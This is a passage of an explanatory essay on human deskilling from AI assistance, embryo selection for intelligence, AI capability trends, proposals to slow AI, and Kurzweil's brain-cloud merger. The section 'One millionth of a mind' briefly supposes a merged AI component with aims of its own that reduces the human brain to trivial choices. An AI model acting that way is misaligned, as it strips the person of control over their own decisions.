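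Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This fits an earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and others, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a box to appear may still know how to search. The patient is no better off until the habit changes, but a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

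Budzyń and his co-author told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025 the team was more cautious. Replying to letters in the journal that published their study, they wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect was real.

A Norwegian trial has since looked for a lasting effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

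| Share of procedures with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was measurably better or worse than at the start. This study was not randomised either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss or gain.

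The two results may both be right. When Budzyń's team measured how well the Polish doctors performed without AI, the doctors were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the software, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

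In a three-year study by Okumura and others, endoscopists' unassisted detection of adenomas did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding them improved faster. The result is encouraging, but three years of ordinary practice might have produced some of the improvement.

Even if using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, clinics may find more adenomas overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If doctors gained that much with AI and lost 6 points without it, a clinic's overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than 6 ÷ (6 + 14.4), or about 29%, of its colonoscopies.

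The real threshold could be higher. Budzyń's team warn that doctors in the control groups of such trials may already have lost some skill, which would make AI look better than it is. If that lost skill accounted for 6 of the 14.4 points, the true gain would be 8.4 points and the clinic would need AI in about 42% of procedures. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from AI, would have no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

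### Learning with an assistant

All these endoscopists could do the job before they had AI. A beginner who relies on an assistant from the start may never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. A randomly chosen half got a chatbot that could write complete solutions. All the programmers were told to finish two programming tasks as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

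Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The paper also puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is large either way. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. It trailed the other group by the most on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

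Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
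| Handed everything to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then gradually handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked the AI again and again to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. The two people with the highest scores started like those who handed everything over, but then asked the AI to explain what it had written. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose how to work, so perhaps curious people both ask more questions and learn more.

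Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure what a year of such work would do. The chatbot was also an older model that users had to type questions to. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer agents, which need fewer instructions, because writing a question makes people think about the problem. This unflattering result came from Anthropic's own researchers, which is somewhat more reassuring because the company sells coding assistants.

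*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse than the others once the AI was removed. Weaker solvers may have asked more often in the first place, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

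Other trials show people learning more with AI. At Harvard in autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and his colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor that guided them through problems step by step. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with one of two chatbots or with neither. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored higher in practice, but then did 17% worse than the control group in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did no measurable harm in the exam. The tutor's design evidently matters a great deal, though neither trial shows gains that last for months.

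*The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a similar split in earlier research. In one randomised experiment, students helped by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to monitor and direct their own thinking. Other researchers found small to medium improvements in students' reasoning when AI gave them feedback over several rounds or made them compare options.

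A widely reported MIT study adds little to this. Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues recorded brain activity through the scalp while people wrote essays with or without ChatGPT. Only 54 people took part and 18 returned for the last session, which critics thought was far too few to support claims of lasting harm.

Over longer periods, the effect of AI may depend on why people are practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that may reflect AI use. Users with a stronger pattern improved more slowly, except those connected with two elite contests that forbid AI. Among recent users who reached one of those contests, those whose practice had moved furthest towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. Perhaps people who know they will be tested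 without AI use it to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. But the contests also select people who learn well, so they may not have changed how anyone studied.

### Freed capacity or lost skill

A radiologist who hands some of her work to an AI has more time for other patients. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support cut the scan-reading workload by about 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The number of cancers found between screenings did not rise, which suggests that the time savings did not come from less careful reading.

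People may also spend the time saved on another part of the same job. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. An endoscopist who no longer has to scrutinise every frame might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

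An AI assistant can be wrong in ways that only a skilled person would notice. In another letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that AI helps endoscopists less with serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. A doctor who has learned to look for the software's boxes may miss the polyps it does not mark. By the override calculation in the chess section, a person who catches 30% of the AI's mistakes instead of 60% can override only half as many of its right answers before overriding does more harm than good.

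Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a bill of £4,000 for two coffees is wrong. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering the exact form of commands to matter less than understanding what code does. People could safely forget a good deal if they kept the skills needed for checking, but the AI group's largest deficit was in finding errors.

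Even skilled people cannot detect some AI failures by looking at one case at a time. Sánchez describes an AI for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but staff had not noticed the problem in their daily work. Detecting it required comparing the predictions with what happened to many patients.

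Ordinary productivity figures won't show whether AI has freed people to do other work or eroded their skills, because output can rise in both cases. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the data companies collect about AI use reveal much more about how people use existing skills than about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. A firm full of experienced programmers could look healthy for years while its juniors learned very little.

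To tell whether people have lost a skill or only changed their habits, employers and hospitals would have to test them without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods of work without it. Testers could also plant mistakes in the AI's answers and count how many people catch. If performance falls when the AI is switched off but recovers within a few days, people have probably only changed their habits. If they need months of retraining, they have lost a skill, and the employer would have to decide whether anyone still needs it.

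Beginners have no earlier skill level to recover, so researchers have to compare them with people who learned without AI. Such people may become hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. When they repeated the study with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

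## Embryo selection, and whether biology can keep pace

To keep up with AI systems that improve every few months, people would have to become more capable than any earlier generation, not just preserve their existing skills. The most concrete biological proposal is embryo selection, in which parents having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose among their embryos partly by predicted intelligence. Companies already sell it, and geneticists have published enough data to estimate its effects.

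### How embryo selection works

A clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo to read its DNA. Software then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of gene variants. The estimates of these effects come from very large studies of adults, in which researchers look for variants more common in people who do well on intelligence tests. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score.

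Nobody changes any DNA, so the parents get a child they could have had anyway. On average, that child's advantage over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = spread among siblings × expected best of n draws × accuracy of the predictor

The spread is the standard deviation among siblings, which measures how far they typically differ from their family's average. The expected best of n draws is how many standard deviations above average the highest of n embryos should be, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor.

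Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out the gain for an ideal predictor. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reports their figures, they assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points and found that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points:

7.5 × 1.54 × 1 = 11.5

The 7.5 points cover only genetic differences. Test makers scale IQ so that the standard deviation in the whole population is 15 points. If common gene variants account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and half of that lies between siblings, the genetic standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points.

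Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. The best of a hundred embryos is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average, so selecting with an ideal predictor would add about 19 points. That is roughly 60% more than selecting from ten embryos, and a typical IVF cycle produces only about five.

### What a real predictor can do

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested the idea with the predictors of the time, which explained about 5% of the variance in intelligence. They paired the genomes of real adults as couples and simulated ten or more embryos for each couple. The highest-scoring of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the family average. With five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 points.

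Predictors have improved since. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that, by its own account, explains about 19% of the variance in mental ability between siblings. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The accuracy is the square root of 0.19, or 0.436. Because this measures the score against people's actual ability, the spread has to include differences that don't come from genes. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, the full spread is 15 × √½, or about 10.6 points. For ten embryos the gain is then

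10.6 × 1.54 × 0.436 = 7.1

| Predictor | Gain from best of five | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 predictor, as simulated by Karavani and colleagues | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| Nucleus's 2026 predictor, if its accuracy is as claimed | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Ideal predictor, with Shulman and Bostrom's spread | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The company's estimates are about 5 and 7 points, so its arithmetic is sound if its accuracy figure is correct. The 14 points it advertises is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. This is a misleading measure of the benefit, because parents who don't select would get an average embryo, not the worst one.

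An average gain is also a poor guide to the result for any one child. Karavani and colleagues give an example with ten embryos, average parents and a score that explains 15% of the variance. Without selection, the child's IQ would have a 95% chance of falling between 73 and 127. With selection, the range would be 88 to 125, centred on about 106, on the generous assumption that the score and the parents' own abilities together capture everything heritable. The selected child would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

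Many embryos also fail to become babies, and the best one may not survive freezing or may not implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with 2016 predictors would gain about 3 IQ points. After accounting for the number of eggs and the losses in two groups of real IVF patients, the estimates fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. Even if a 2026 predictor more than doubled those two lower figures, they would stay below 2 points.

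### What geneticists dispute

Several companies now sell such predictions. One of them, Herasight, screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*).

A score that predicts differences between strangers can fail to predict differences between siblings. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that people with similar genes often live in the same regions and share social circumstances, so a score may partly reflect where people live and how well off they are. That part of the score would be useless for choosing between one couple's embryos, which would grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore treats tests on siblings as essential for these companies. Nucleus did test siblings, which answers much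 of this objection. But its siblings all had European ancestry, and scores generally work less well for people whose ancestry is missing from the training data. The 19% figure also depends partly on a standard upward correction, which the company made because the Biobank's test is an imperfect measure of ability.

The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides may have a point, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average result and still usually miss the best embryo. Karavani and colleagues found that in 28 large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest, even though height scores explained about a quarter of the variance, more than Nucleus claims for intelligence.

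Doctors' organisations are more negative. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and would allow it only in supervised research. In a document mainly about screening for disease, ASRM (2026) places selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. Its European counterpart, ESHRE, considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable. That unreliability is a good reason not to promise parents a clever child, but it is a weaker objection to the average gain, which could be real even if nobody can predict which families will get it.

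The case for screening may be better for some diseases. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from geneticist Sasha Gusev's newsletter The Infinitesimal, says selecting for continuous traits is of limited use, but reports studies in which choosing the embryo with the lowest disease score cut relative risk by up to about half.

### Whether parents should choose

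Price is the most obvious ethical problem. Parents, many of them from the technology elite, were paying up to $50,000 for services that included screening for IQ, according to a report in *The Wall Street Journal* cited by UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine. Cheaper tests would help, but each family would still need IVF, which is expensive and physically hard on the woman. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it. If a tenth of children gained 7 IQ points, the average would rise by 0.7.

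The effect would be larger among the highest scorers. If the selected children averaged 107 and had the usual standard deviation of 15, about four times as many of them would score above 145 as in a population averaging 100. That might matter for science, which perhaps depends heavily on a few unusually able people. It would do little for everyone else, and could leave unselected children further behind.

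Other critics object to the idea of better and worse children. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents are morally obliged to select the child who can expect the best life. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that this reasoning leads to a world rather like the one eugenicists wanted a century ago. If parents must choose whatever produces the best outcome, they have little room to want different things for their children. Savulescu's defenders can answer that parents would decide, whereas the old eugenicists had governments sterilise people by force. That difference is enormous, but competition for school places and jobs could still pressure parents who would rather not select embryos, much as Ball expects it to push people into merging with AI.

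Embryo selection also does nothing for anybody already alive. Strictly speaking, it doesn't enhance the selected child either, because without selection the parents would have had a different child. Selection can make a population more capable only as new generations replace older ones.

### A generation beside a doubling time

Parents who chose an embryo early in 2027 would have a baby later that year and a 25-year-old in 2052. A reasonable estimate is that it would take twenty to thirty years before a selected child could contribute to research or government. Better predictors would not shorten this delay, because the child still has to grow up.

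METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

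METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", but METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. A correction to its method in March had already lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

IQ points and task lengths measure different things, so comparing them can't show how many times faster AI is improving than people. An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age. It has no meaningful zero, and a 7-point gain doesn't measure an amount of work. METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks, and an AI that completes half of them may still be too unreliable to work alone.

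Extending the trend over a whole generation would also be silly. If the length doubles every four months, it doubles 75 times in 25 years. Starting from 16 hours, that would give a task about five billion times as long as the age of the universe.

Getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes only seven doublings (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048), or 28 months at four months each. If progress slowed to a fifth of that rate, it would take just under 12 years, and the child from the 2027 embryo would be about eleven. AI could stall before then, but even a severe slowdown would leave selected children too young to affect what happens.

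### Faster biological methods

Shulman and Bostrom thought that ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much more from iterated embryo selection, in which scientists would breed several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born. Scientists would

1. select the embryos with the highest scores,
2. turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, within six months or less,
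3. combine these to make new embryos, and
4. repeat the process until the gains were large enough.

Ten rounds of selection might take five years instead of 250. The resulting children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Scientists would also have to start with many donors or use some of the selection to avoid the harms of inbreeding. Branwen thought the method was more than ten years away, perhaps several decades.

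Gene editing might also allow larger changes. *How to Make Superbabies*, an online essay by advocates, claims that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes paired with IQ scores, could give someone a stronger predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. This goes far beyond any demonstrated result. Branwen notes that each edit adds little and may damage the cell, and that scientists usually know which variants correlate with a trait but not which ones cause it.

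AI could help with some of these problems, for instance by finding the variants that matter. But with either method, the child still has to grow up. An interface like Neuralink's would reach adults sooner, though a faster connection would not make them better at understanding the information it carried.

### Slowing AI instead

People could also give themselves more time by slowing AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most drastic proposal of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think researchers don't know how to align a superintelligence and would not get a second chance if the first one went wrong. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, enforced through controls on advanced chips. They suggest using the time to make some people much more intelligent,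 in the hope that those people could solve alignment or at least recognise when a plan would fail.

This plan avoids Altman's proposal of merging people with an AI that might be dangerous, but it works only if the halt lasts long enough. If iterated selection took ten years to develop and its first children needed another 25 to become researchers, governments would have to maintain the halt for at least 35 years. During that time computers would probably get cheaper, and more people would learn how to build the forbidden systems. Ball's worry about the surveillance and coercion that strict limits would require becomes more serious the longer the limits have to last. Methods that worked on adults would make the plan much easier, but nobody has shown that any drug or gene therapy can raise adult intelligence nearly enough.

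It is also unclear whether smarter people would make AI safer. In *New Paper* (2013), which announced Shulman and Bostrom's research, MIRI wrote that iterated selection might be the only method besides brain emulation that could raise intelligence enough to substantially change the odds of safe AI, but that it was unclear whether the change would be for better or worse. Smarter people might be wiser and more likely to get AI right. But they might also build it sooner, because many people can work on making AI powerful at the same time, while the work of making it safe is harder to divide. A strict halt to AI development would prevent this acceleration for as long as it held.

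Most calls in 2026 were for less than a halt. In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged slower development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

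A letter cannot bind anyone, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei's proposal deals with this better because it includes coordination, but he cannot deliver that by himself. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sceptics can add that a leading company would benefit if everybody slowed down together, since it would keep its lead. That is a reason to examine the terms of any agreement closely, though Amodei could have this interest and still be right about the danger.

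Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. If AI would have found a cure for some cancer in 2030, a five-year delay would mean that people die of that cancer who could have been cured. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the extra time would reduce that risk, and people disagree widely about both.

A moderate slowdown in AI progress could do a good deal to reduce the cultural lag that Ogburn described, but almost nothing to help biology catch up. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the seven doublings in the earlier calculation would take 56 months instead of 28. In the extra 28 months, a legislature could pass a law and a worker could retrain, but a child born from an embryo selected at the start of those months would still be a toddler at the end.

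### Whether morals lag as well

Savulescu, who wanted parents to select the best children, also thinks intelligence may be the wrong thing to raise first. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), he and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argue that human moral psychology developed in small groups whose members could harm only those nearby. People still care most about their family and the near future, and one suffering child often moves them more than a statistic about thousands. These habits did less damage when the worst weapon was a spear, but modern technology lets a small group kill millions. It also lets millions of people jointly cause harms such as climate change while hardly noticing their own part.

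Persson and Savulescu conclude that people need moral enhancement, mainly through education but perhaps through drugs or genetic changes if researchers find safe ones. In 2008 they warned that making people cleverer without making them morally better could increase the danger, because it would speed up the science that produces new weapons. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on enhanced researchers. A scientist with an IQ of 180 could be just as ambitious, loyal to one country or careless about strangers as a scientist with an IQ of 130.

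The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that moral behaviour has changed far faster than biology. In 1750 slavery was legal in much of the world, and by 1900 most countries had abolished it, although human genes were almost the same. Campaigns, laws and greater security led people to extend their concern to strangers. If people can do this without new drugs or genes, human nature limits moral progress much less than Persson and Savulescu suggest. But abolition took well over a century, and its supporters could learn from failed attempts and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think the builders of a superintelligence could not try again after a failure.

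## Moving the mind into software, and whether the person survives

Embryo selection cannot keep up with AI because the children have to grow up first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants to extend the brains of living adults instead, by connecting them to computers and adding capacity as computers get cheaper. If this worked, the human part of a merger could improve about as fast as the machine part, which would remove one reason to worry that humans will become marginal. But nearly all of the resulting mind would be outside the skull, so it is unclear whether the person would have kept up with AI or been replaced by it.

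### Kurzweil's plan

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it by text cannot tell it from a person. He treats this as human-level AI. In the 2030s, he expects tiny devices to link the upper layers of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, to simulated neurons in the cloud. The machine portions of people's minds would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological portions. He thinks people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, which he calls the Singularity.

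His confidence comes mostly from the falling price of computing. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as in 2005, and he says the amount doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, going from a thousandfold increase to a millionfold increase takes ten doublings, or just over 13 years. Somebody who reached a thousandfold increase in 2032 would reach a millionfold increase in 2045, so his later dates are at least consistent with each other.

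In a passage that Znews published in Vietnamese translation, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, or fewer. He used to give a higher figure. On a question-and-answer page about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he put it at 10¹⁶ and mentioned other estimates a hundred times lower. An appendix to that book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), shows how much the answer depends on the level of detail. To simulate the important quirks of every neuron and connection, he multiplied

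10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

The figure of 10¹⁴ is only one operation per second for each connection. Kurzweil can accept a lower number because he only wants a machine that an outside observer could not distinguish from a brain. He leaves out biological processes that probably have nothing to do with thinking, such as changes to the DNA inside a neuron. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a fairly similar answer in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. After consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods, he thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough to match what a brain can do.

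If these figures are roughly right, computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Kurzweil says a 2023 Google Cloud machine could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would be as much as 260,000 brains. The harder task is connecting such a machine to a living person.

Kurzweil thinks an interface between the brain and the cloud can ignore most brain activity, which happens below the top layers of the neocortex and includes jobs such as regulating digestion. He concludes that millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections would be enough. He assumes that the top layers hold all the information the cloud needs. If abstract thought depends heavily on activity below them, his estimate could be far too low.

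### His record, and the devices so far

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029. The prediction looked eccentric for a long time. AI experts surveyed in 2018 collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060, but by May 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus had come to agree with Kurzweil's date. He deserves credit for holding to it, but his record on other matters is weaker. When Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers check the predictions for 2019 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they judged more than half of them false.

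Kurzweil has been as consistent in his predictions about brain devices as in those about AI, but there has been less progress to support them. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain?* (2013), he already expected computers the size of blood cells to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He could be wrong about this even if he is right about AI, because cheaper chips do not make it much easier to get a device safely into a brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the date of 2045 largely to trends in computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would transform society. Neither shows when a merger would become possible.

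Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so ten million connections would be nearly 10,000 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the rate at which researchers can collect data from neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If implants improved at that pace, a 10,000-fold gain would take about 34 years, until around 2060.

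A breakthrough could bring it sooner. Researchers can already record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, by making the cells glow when they are active. But the mouse has to be under a microscope, usually with its head clamped, and the images are taken too slowly to show every spike. Kurzweil's devices would have to work in people who were walking around, and to send signals into the brain as well as out of it.

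Kurzweil expects nanobots to reach the brain through its smallest blood vessels, without surgery. The nearest thing to this may be a project at Subsense, a Californian company that he joined as an adviser in September 2026. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles like a nasal spray, after which a cap containing magnetic coils would read and stimulate their neurons (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company has raised $27 million and done some experiments on mice. It displayed a non-working mock-up of the cap at the event where it announced Kurzweil's appointment.

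### One millionth of a mind

Suppose the plan succeeds anyway. If a merged mind has a million times the capacity of the brain it started from, the brain supplies one millionth of the total:

10¹⁴ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁴) = 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001%

If anything, a million is a low reading of Kurzweil's forecast. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him using that number, but in his book he writes "many millions-fold". In an older interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he spoke of a billionfold increase, but for the whole civilisation of people and machines. Even at the thousandfold stage of the 2030s, the brain would do only 0.1% of the thinking. At the millionfold stage, it would do about 32 seconds of each year's thinking.

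Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that the non-biological portion of people's intelligence "will predominate". He doesn't see this as a loss, because he counts the machine portion as part of the person.

The brain could still matter even if it made up only a small share of the merged system. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one. They tend to have clumsy movements and slurred speech, but some work and raise families. Most of what they want and decide evidently comes from the other fifth. Similarly, someone who commissions a house may do none of the building and still decide where every room goes.

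Control depends on whether the mind would have acted differently if the brain's preferences had been different. In principle, an engineer could test this by changing a preference in the biological part, leaving the cloud part alone, and seeing whether the person's decisions changed, then doing the reverse. A brain that did only a millionth of the computation might still determine nearly every important decision, or it might determine none of them.

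The result would depend on how the two parts worked together. The cloud might generate options and leave the choice to the brain. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second, a brain can pick one of about a thousand options every second. But a cloud part running a million times as fast would reach a million such choices in that second, so it would have to select which one to pass to the brain. The brain would stay in charge only if the cloud reliably passed on the choices that mattered most to the person. A system that selected badly, or that had aims of its own, could leave the brain making trivial choices.

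Kurzweil's design seems to give the brain even less than this. He wants to stack the new layers on top of the neocortex to handle thoughts more abstract than any the brain can have by itself. To show how much people would gain, he imagines a monkey watching a film. It can see that people are talking, but it cannot follow the dialogue or work out from the armour that the story is set in the Middle Ages. But in a merged mind, the biological part would be in the monkey's position, unable to follow the plans formed in the layers above it. It might still supply hunger, affection and fear, and the upper layers might still act on these, much as Musk says the cortex serves the limbic system.

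The brain could also keep its influence by shaping the cloud part at the start. If the new layers learned what to value from years of the person's thoughts, they might go on acting as the person would have wished. The person's character would then have a lasting effect, but the brain would no longer be needed. When it died, the merged mind would lose one millionth of its capacity and might barely notice.

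### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

Whole brain emulation skips the merged stage and puts the entire mind into software. The method has three main steps.

1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
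3. **Simulate.** Programmers give each neuron and connection a set of equations, run them on a computer, and connect the result to a robotic or virtual body.

Recordings from living brains help with the last step, because a wiring map leaves out a good deal about how the neurons behave.

Zanichelli and colleagues draw a stricter distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation can produce the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might copy her style and opinions well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the holiday or know that it didn't. Anyone who hopes to live on through a chatbot trained on their writing is therefore hoping for much less than uploading.

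The table shows how much of each animal's wiring researchers have mapped. The fly's neuron count comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* and the mouse's from The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals |
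| Fruit fly | Over 166,000, including the nerve cord | Complete brain of a female; brain and nerve cord of a male |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain |

The worm C. elegans gives reason to doubt that a map of a brain's wiring is enough to emulate it. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation. The best models reproduce its zigzag crawl, or predict the activity of its neurons for about 20 seconds. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched the others, the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

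Work on the fly has gone better. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, after people spent 33 working years correcting the software's tracing. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a model the same year. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a simple model in which every neuron had identical settings. The strength of each link depended only on the number of connections in the connectome, multiplied by one constant that the team found by trial and error. Yet when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding.

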